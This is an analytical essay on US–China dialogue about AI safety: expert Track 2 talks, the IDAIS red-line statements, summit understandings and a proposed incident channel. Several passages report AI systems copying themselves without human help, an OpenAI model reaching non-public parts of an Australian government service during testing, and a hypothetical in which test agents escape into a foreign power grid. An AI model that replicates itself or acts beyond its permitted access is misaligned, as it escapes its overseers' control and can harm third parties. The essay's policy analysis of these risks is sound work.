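Participants normally agree that they may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, joined several such talks in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. Sacks says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that people are more candid because they don't have to reach a public consensus.

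Chinese participants usually need approval from their university or institute, and sometimes from officials above it, so their attendance suggests that someone in authority was willing to allow the conversation. Company engineers now often need permission to travel as well.

After the meetings, participants brief officials at home. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, says in Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) that participants pass assessments and proposals to decision-making departments. Officials can also ask a participant to try out a proposal they don't yet want to make themselves. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" about the results.

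### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

This series began in July 2019, when people from Brookings asked Fu Ying at a peace forum in Beijing whether the two sides could talk about AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Participants described their methods in a public discussion, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on subjects such as how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thinks these memos were among the most useful things the teams did. Each team learned from them that the other understood the dangers of military AI. If Americans believe that Chinese developers don't understand these dangers, they may conclude that caution is pointless and rush their own systems into service.

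This is one of the clearest recorded examples of contact correcting a misperception. Technical understanding is harder to fake than good intentions, because someone who doesn't understand how a model fails can't easily write a good technical memo about it. The memos were therefore strong evidence of what the other team knew, though weak evidence of what its government wanted. Meserole also believes the memos helped his side argue against deploying military AI too early, but he names no decision that changed.

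Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios about military AI accidents for the teams. She made sure nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and at in-person meetings she put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and the differences between their proposals showed what each feared most.

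The teams also found that they used the same words differently, so they wrote a glossary, which they published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, says the group working on "meaningful human control" wanted to agree on a definition and to learn why the two sides understood the term differently. More than a year after the glossary was published, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) still found no shared understanding of human control among states.

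Xiao Qian said the dialogue had built trust among its experts but that tension between the governments had limited its progress. Edelman said in 2026 that the talks rested on mutual interest and that the governments did not trust each other. The two statements are compatible, since experts can trust each other when their governments do not. In the contact experiments, too, people's views of individuals improved more than their views of the group.

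### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known meetings of scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, now runs the series, according to the organisers' account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement.

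| Meeting | Signatories besides the four conveners | Most specific recommendation or warning |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Max Tegmark, Yi Zeng | Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, the head of Zhipu | No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help |
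| Venice, September 2024 | Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; an Anthropic researcher | Above a set level of capability, developers should have to make a quantitative case that a model is safe before deploying it |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton, Fu Ying, two people from a Chinese state research academy | An international body should coordinate standards and verification for actions that AI must never take |
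| London, 2026 | Other AI researchers | Within a year, people with little technical skill will have some cyberattack abilities that only states have now |

In Beijing the signatories drew five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An AI system should not copy or improve itself, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its makers about its ability to do any of these things. The signatories also repeated the call to spend a third of research budgets on safety. The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), proposes funds for research on verification, including ways for one state to check another's claims about large training runs.

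All of this is advice to governments and companies. The signatories promised nothing themselves, though some of them could have. The Beijing signatories included Zhipu's chief executive and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, yet no leading developer appears to have announced that it spends a third of its research budget on safety. A company that did so, and let outsiders check its accounts, would send a much costlier signal than a signature.

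The statements show that some of China's most eminent computer scientists worry publicly about losing control of AI, which a sceptical American could have doubted in 2022. Researchers also seem to have taken the red lines seriously. In December 2024 Pan Xudong and his colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an AI system built on a Meta model had copied itself without human help in 50% of trials, and one built on an Alibaba model had done so in 90%. Pan signed the next IDAIS statement. The team might well have run these tests even without the red lines, because Western laboratories were already studying the same danger.

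The scientists met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. The organisers say the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines, and Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* took the presence of officials as a sign of tacit government support. But officials can be polite to famous visitors without changing policy. The organisers mention no similar meeting with senior American officials, so the statements may have reached the Chinese government more easily than the American one.

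The London statement is easier to test than the others because its signatories made a prediction with a date. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) appeared on 3 June 2026, so anyone can check by mid-2027 whether amateurs have gained such abilities.

### Smaller meetings in 2026

Fynn Heide, head of the Safe AI Forum, led a delegation to China in March 2026. On 10 March the forum held a workshop at Fudan with nearly 20 experts, including people from Zhejiang and Tongji universities and a start-up that tests AI models. They discussed domestic rules for advanced AI, international agreements and future cooperation, according to *Global AI Governance Workshop* (Zhong, 2026). The delegation also held a safety seminar with Yao and others at Tsinghua. In July, during Shanghai's main AI conference, CnAISDA organised a closed-door discussion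 of testing and critical infrastructure, according to the Institute for AI International Governance (2026), one of the hosts.

In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Li Yaqi cites the Fudan workshop as evidence that research cooperation on AI governance grew stronger while official cooperation collapsed. The workshop shows that Western visitors could still be heard in Shanghai. But an afternoon's discussion among 20 people is very little cooperation, and Zhong mentions no joint text, project or follow-up date.

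### Joint scientific assessments

Some Western and Chinese scientists have also written longer reports together. The largest is the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned and Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Twenty-nine countries, including China, and the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, but the experts had full control of the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The 2026 edition endorses no policy, which makes it easier for rival governments to take part but also leaves them free to ignore its implications.

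There is some evidence that people use the report. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian took its three kinds of risk (misuse, malfunctions and harm to society) as a possible agenda for the new government talks. An American official who had read the report would know what she meant by each, which would save time at a first meeting but wouldn't bring the two governments any closer to agreeing on what to do.

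Singapore has organised a similar effort on research priorities. According to Li, 88 people from 11 countries signed the first Singapore Consensus in 2025. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which followed a meeting that May, lists participants from Fudan, Zhejiang University and Huawei. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Yi Zeng and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who wrote the 2020 paper on mistrust together, led a similar report with about 40 contributors for China's World Internet Conference. The Cyberspace Administration, a powerful Chinese regulator, organises that conference. This gives the report a direct route to the regulator, but it also gives Western readers more reason to wonder how freely the Chinese contributors could write.

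### Did Track 2 produce the 2024 nuclear statement?

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, takes part in Track 2 talks on military AI. He told NPR that the agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons was "only possible" because of years of quiet Track 2 dialogue on that topic.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team in the Brookings dialogue, made a more modest claim. He said the two teams had found that they agreed on human control of nuclear launches, and that the presidents later endorsed the principle. Both statements are true, but they don't show that the experts' agreement led to the presidents' endorsement.

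The American half of the agreement needs little explanation, because the United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Britain and France took the same position that year. China had never said so before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Shanahan's claim is therefore about why China agreed, and confirming it would take evidence from Beijing. A dated report from a Chinese participant to the foreign ministry or the armed forces would help, especially if officials reused its wording or arguments. So would testimony from a Chinese official that the government had resisted the idea until its own experts recommended it.

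No such evidence is public. Three Chinese members of the dialogue spoke at the Brookings event two months after the presidents' agreement, and none claimed credit for it. They may have had good reason to keep quiet, since a Chinese scholar gains little by claiming to have guided Xi. Still, the claim rests on what Americans have said about a Chinese decision.

There were several other possible causes:

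- Many governments were discussing human control in multilateral meetings. Shanahan himself, in Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus, and that consensus could have influenced China without any Track 2 talks.
- American and Chinese officials had raised the danger of a computer-triggered nuclear war directly at their Geneva talks that May, according to The Japan Times (2024).
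- The promise cost neither side much. The Edge Singapore reports Sullivan's explanation that neither country had seemed about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI.
- Biden was about to leave office and this was his last meeting with Xi as president, so both governments had a reason to look for something easy to announce.

In a similar case, Track 2 work did not produce an agreement. American and Chinese experts spent years on the danger that a cyberattack could disrupt nuclear command systems, and published a joint paper, *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021). Lu Chuanying, one of its Chinese authors, also belongs to the Brookings dialogue. Jiang (2026) writes that the two governments' actions did not reflect Track 2 participants' warnings about this danger. This suggests that quiet dialogue alone is not enough. The human-control promise was much easier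 to make than limits on cyber operations, which both governments use for spying.

Track 2 talks probably helped by making the principle familiar to Chinese experts and giving American officials some confidence that Beijing might accept it, but the evidence falls well short of showing that the talks were essential.

### How military talks resumed

China cut off several channels between the US and Chinese armed forces after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran was later the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. She told NPR that the administration used Track 2 meetings to float ideas about how military talks might resume, including their level and topics. Officials then negotiated these ideas through formal channels. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks.

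Unlike Shanahan, Beran held office at the time and describes each step of the process. She is also about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs Track 2 dialogues, so she has some interest in their reputation. Other things had also changed before the summit. Beijing had refused to let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, meet his American counterpart while American sanctions on Li remained in place, but Xi removed Li in October 2023, weeks before the summit.

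Even if Beran is entirely right, the ideas came from officials. The experts passed them to the other side at a time when it might have publicly refused a formal proposal. This is useful, but it depends on officials wanting to send a message, and some participants say the Trump administration engages less with Track 2 than earlier administrations did.

### The comparison with Pugwash

Supporters of scientific dialogue often point to the Cold War, as the IDAIS signatories did in Beijing. Their best precedents are the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles.

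The treaty rested on the idea that missile defences can speed up an arms race. If one country builds them, its rival can no longer be sure of striking back after an attack, so it builds more missiles. Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), traces how a group of American strategists and scientists developed such ideas, brought them into the US government and then spread them to Soviet colleagues. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), follows the Soviet side. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defences but did not convince their Soviet listeners. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, still angrily rejected the same argument from the American defence secretary in 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

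Scientists were only one cause of this change. Soviet engineers had trouble building a defence that American missiles couldn't overwhelm, and the American defence programme gave Moscow something to bargain for. But Evangelista could show that well-placed Soviet scientists took up the argument at home. He used Soviet sources and interviews that became available as the Cold War ended, and nobody has comparable access to Chinese decisions on AI.

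The comparison fails in several ways. The Soviet state owned all of its missiles, and some of the Soviet scientists at Pugwash advised its leaders directly. Companies build most advanced AI, so an expert who persuades a minister may still have to persuade a company such as Alibaba. AI is also harder to inspect than missile defences. It changes quickly too: the argument had eight years to gain acceptance between the Indian conference and the treaty, but eight years before 2026 the most capable language models could barely write a coherent page.

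AI experts also lack an idea as persuasive as the argument that limiting missile defences served each government's own security, whatever it thought of the other. The nearest equivalent would be that a secret lead in AI makes the country that holds it less safe, because it frightens the rival into taking risks with systems neither side can control. Some people at these meetings believe this, but Amodei's proposal to slow down from a position of greater American strength shows that even worried Americans often believe the opposite.

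### What critics say, and how participants reply

Critics complain that the same few people attend everything. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* largely support this complaint, since 21 of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai had signed at least one earlier statement. Yao, Zeng and Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, also signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. An article in China-US Focus complains that most people in Track 2 talks on AI work on foreign policy or military affairs and too few know the technology. This is less true of IDAIS than of the security dialogues.

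Participants reply that they need to know each other. Meserole says the Brookings dialogue survived the move to video calls during the pandemic because its members had already shared dinners and private conversations. Xiao adds that more than 20 other Chinese experts contribute to the project without attending every round. A good series probably needs both a stable core and new people. The 11 newcomers in Shanghai, including a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun, are a reasonable start.

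A harder problem is that Chinese participants may repeat official positions. Li writes that Western researchers have to consider whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or a message from the state. At the Brookings event, an audience member asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared. Schneider said the Americans had published their policies and were still waiting for similar public statements from China, and no Chinese speaker answered the question. The Chinese speakers did not give a single shared position on whether AI will match human intelligence, though. Lu said current methods would not achieve it, while Xiao described a fierce debate among Chinese experts.

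Visitors can also learn from official positions when a well-connected person explains them. AI Safety in China notes that the experts' published views are not government policy but help shape the debate inside China. A visitor who hears several scholars repeat the same statement learns what they are allowed to say, and may learn more if another scholar leaves it out.

The statements are not binding, and governments may ignore them. Edelman thinks this freedom lets people explore ideas, and that officials don't have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study. Scott Kennedy of CSIS, who also takes part in such talks, told NPR that they can gain time and lay groundwork but can't replace leadership by governments. Even the groundwork can be inadequate. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings dialogue with helping to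 prepare for the 2024 Geneva talks, but Ryan Hass, a member of the dialogue, calls those talks "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

Participants who want Washington's attention have started to argue that the talks are a source of intelligence on China. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that, according to former officials, talks on AI safety give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Li urges Americans to treat this research cooperation as intelligence, not as a concession. This argument may well win over suspicious members of Congress, but Chinese officials who have to approve scientists' trips can read it too, and it gives them a good reason to refuse or to send someone who knows less.

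## What talks between governments have produced

American and Chinese officials have reached several understandings on AI since 2023. Apart from one formal agreement on science, these consist of a few sentences that each government published separately, so readers have to compare two versions to learn what the two sides agreed.

### From Bletchley to the last meeting between Biden and Xi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, China joined the United States, Britain and the EU in declaring that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The next day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain refused. That statement had little to do with catastrophic risks, so whether a government signed it is weak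 evidence of how seriously it takes them.

At the Geneva talks in May 2024, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. This mismatch helps to explain why the Americans talked about safety and the Chinese about trade restrictions. The governments issued separate summaries and held no second round before Biden left office.

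In Peru on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published that commitment in nearly the same words, which makes it the clearest text on AI they have produced. But it covers only the final decision. If an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had a few minutes to respond, a human would still control the decision, as the two leaders promised, but might well base it on the false report.

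A month later the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement, which had lapsed in August after two short extensions. The new version runs for five years, covers only basic research, and includes terms on two-way data sharing and the safety of visiting researchers. Washington emphasised these limits and safeguards, while Beijing mainly announced the extension. The renewal is the only step in the record that narrowed cooperation, and the only one with detailed legal terms. Negotiators who expect abuse may find it easier to write exact rules for a small area than for a large one.

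### Beijing, New York and Washington in 2026

China's foreign ministry announced the AI dialogue after the May 2026 Beijing summit, but the United States issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Trump and Bessent confirmed the plan only informally.

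They also described its purpose differently. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while the Chinese spokesman spoke of AI serving human civilisation, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. American officials could therefore have expected talks about terrorists and hackers, while Chinese officials could have expected talks about development.

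The next discussion took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, represented the United States. The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains one sentence on AI. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent called the New York meeting "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)).

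One advantage of putting AI under the trade talks is that He and Bessent meet often and can reach their presidents. But neither man's staff tests AI models, and both men negotiate over tariffs, so either side can more easily treat a safety measure as something to exchange for concessions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS had advised in May that the governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

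The Washington summit that followed produced the fullest pair of American and Chinese accounts. The American column below draws on the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times, and on Trump's remarks. The Chinese column draws on Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi's account of the visit, and a Chinese spokesperson quoted in Al Bayan (2026), an Emirati newspaper.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
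|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Will cover risks and benefits, with another exchange by November | The same, and Wang adds that the two sides will jointly prevent misuse |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | China respects the wording that the Americans use |
| Pace of development | Trump: China wants to stop American progress | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |

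The disagreement about the name is harmless in itself, but it shows how one side's "we don't object" can become "we agreed" in the other side's statement. Trump's remarks are harder to reconcile, and would have given a Chinese official two opposite answers about what he believed about China. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. By the end of the week he was telling reporters that China wanted to hold America back.

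Beijing also made clear that it did not want the bilateral dialogue to replace wider negotiations. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. Xi also offered to host more young Americans. Wang said China had reached its target of 50,000 young American visitors two and a half years early and would invite another 100,000 over the next five years.

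### What the incident channel is

Each government published one sentence on the incident channel. Bessent had pushed for it in New York, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). He later explained that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. In a November speech in New York, he said he still hoped to build the channel with China (*贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能*, ifeng, 2026), so it was probably not yet working two months after the summit.

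Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. In written comments to the news agency AFP, carried by The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. A case from June 2026 shows the difficulty. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had no published rule for deciding whether to call Beijing.

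It is also unclear who would answer. Finance and trade officials negotiated the channel, but a company's engineers would usually be the first to know about a runaway model, and military or intelligence officers the first to suspect an attack. The armed forces have their own lines of communication. Global Times reports that their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that naval officers met in Shanghai later that month. If the Treasury called about an accident while the Pentagon was refusing to comment, Beijing might not know which to believe.

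A hotline is also useless if the other side doesn't answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Finally, neither government has said what should happen after an alert. The sender may have no duty to stop the model, hand over records or answer questions. Li Yan (2026), writing for the Hong Kong site HK01, suggested pairing incident notices with red lines for high-risk behaviour. Li heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the Ministry of State Security, so some people in China's security establishment probably see a use for the channel.

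### An intrusion that might be an attack

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche asked how either government would convince the other that AI agents inside its infrastructure were not attacking it. Suppose an American company is testing agents that look for weaknesses in software. The agents escape the test network and enter the control system of a Chinese electricity company, where they copy passwords and map the machines, much as state hackers preparing for a war would.

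Chinese investigators trace the traffic to the United States. From experience, they believe that 80% of such intrusions are deliberate and the rest are accidents. They also estimate how often the US government would send each kind of message.

| What Washington does | After 20 accidents | After 80 attacks | Chance that it was an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no message | 6 times | 52 times | 90% |
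| Says only that it was an accident | 2 times | 24 times | 92% |
| Sends full details that the Chinese can check | 12 times | 4 times | 25% |

A bare denial is not credible, because an attacker would send one too. The detailed message is convincing because it lists every machine the agents entered, including some the Chinese had not found, and explains how to remove the agents. An attacker who sent that list would lose its access to the machines.

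Honesty also has a drawback for the sender, because the list would show Beijing how good the company's agents are at breaking into computers and which safeguards failed. Washington might prefer to say as little as possible, but the table shows why this would be dangerous. Without a channel, silence would leave the Chinese estimate at about 80%. Once a channel exists and the Chinese expect honest warnings, silence raises it to 90%, even if Washington is silent only because the company has not yet told it.

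If a Chinese company's agents entered an American water system, American officials might assume that 95 of 100 such intrusions were deliberate. They have found Chinese state hackers inside energy, water and communications networks since 2023, according to CSIS, and in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a largely autonomous spying campaign by hackers linked to China. The same detailed message would then lower their estimate only to 61%, so a warning that would reassure Beijing could fail to reassure Washington.

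Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on what to do in the first hours. The victim could disconnect the affected machines immediately, which harms nobody abroad, but wait a day before retaliating. The other government could use that day to make the company stop its agents and preserve the records. This would require little trust on either side, because the victim could still respond if the explanation proved false.

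### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*). He added that AI should not run major military operations by itself, according to a Reuters report in Taiwan's United Daily News.

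China's foreign ministry published a much more general summary. According to the Czech site Centrum.cz, the ministry said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention specific limits on military systems. VOA reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

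Bessent's wording leaves unclear which decisions a human must make. "Any military decisions" would include a ship's gun that fires at an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor, if its software counts as AI, but "major military operations" would not. A general might satisfy either version by approving a whole campaign and letting machines choose the targets. Taken literally, the rule Bessent announced is stricter than the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than a human in every decision.

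The public record does not show why the two accounts differ. Xi may have said only that AI should stay under human control, and Bessent himself may have applied this to the military. Xi may have agreed to more than his government wanted to publish, perhaps because the armed forces had not yet accepted it. Or the leaders may have discussed the matter briefly through interpreters and left with different impressions.

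The gap between the two governments' accounts could damage trust later, even if everyone was sincere. If the Chinese armed forces deployed drones in 2028 that select and attack targets by themselves, Americans who remember Bessent's interview would conclude that Xi had broken his word. Chinese officials would find no such promise in their own summary and conclude that Americans invent commitments to accuse China of violating them.

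China ran a similar risk in May, when it announced a dialogue that the White House had not formally confirmed. The 2024 nuclear statement avoided this problem because both governments published the same commitment. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that their officials would draft an action plan for the wider relationship. A paragraph on military AI in that plan, in both languages, would show whether Bessent's account was right.

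### The dialogue due on 27 November

In September both governments promised to hold another AI exchange in November. United Daily News reported that they had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing for it through the trade consultations. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have published a readout, and there appears to be no news report that the meeting took place.

This silence is unusual. China's commerce ministry described the two countries' farm trade talks of 23 and 24 November the day after they ended, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

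The officials may have postponed the AI meeting. Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and on 4 December Guo was warning against a "technological iron curtain" (Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*). They may instead have counted Shenzhen itself as the promised exchange, as The Korea Times had expected in September, but a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay, published five days after the summit, still described the next dialogue as set for November. Or they may have met and agreed to say nothing, which could even be a sign of serious work. The meeting matters because it was the obvious place to settle who would staff the incident channel and when to use it.

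### A joint text with the Netherlands

European governments have no comparable series of talks with China on advanced AI, but in November 2026 the Netherlands obtained a joint statement with China, which Washington did not. Wang Yi and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, issued it in Beijing, supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site that cited the South China Morning Post. Because both ministers issued the same text, neither can later claim to have agreed to something else.

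The statement sets no specific limits on weapons, and China's record of endorsing such texts is mixed. China endorsed a call for responsible military AI at a conference in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed document from the next conference, in Seoul in 2024.

China also wants the most advanced chipmaking machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes. The two ministers agreed to keep talking about export controls, and Berendsen said he opposed an American bill that would tighten them. Beijing therefore had reasons to please its guest that had little to do with military AI. Still, the Dutch example shows that China will sign a shared text on military AI, at least when the text is general.

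### What the steps would cost a cheat

Most of the steps since 2023 were too cheap to count as costly signals.

| Step | Cost to a government that meant to cheat |
|---|---|
| Signing the Bletchley Declaration | None |
| Attending talks | None, and it might learn something useful |
| Promising human control of nuclear launches | Very little, since few leaders want to give that power to a machine |
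| Renewing the science agreement | Small, because the new terms restrict what it can gain |
| Agreeing to set up the incident channel | None |
| Sending a detailed, checkable warning | High |
| Accepting the Shenzhen understanding | None without definitions or inspection |

Talks can appeal to a side that intends to exploit them. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, one of the former American officials who value the talks as a source of intelligence, also mentioned exploiting China's vulnerabilities.

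Small steps can still be useful. Two hostile governments both want to avoid a war started by a runaway AI program, just as Washington and Moscow both wanted a hotline in 1963 despite distrusting each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but that cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

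The channel could start to produce evidence about each side's aims if the governments first used it for small incidents. A company whose AI agents had entered a minor foreign website could report this through its government within a day, with enough detail for the other side to check. Each report would cause the sender some embarrassment and reveal a little about its models. After several reports, officials would know whether the other side's warnings were usually true before they had to judge a warning about something as serious as a power grid.
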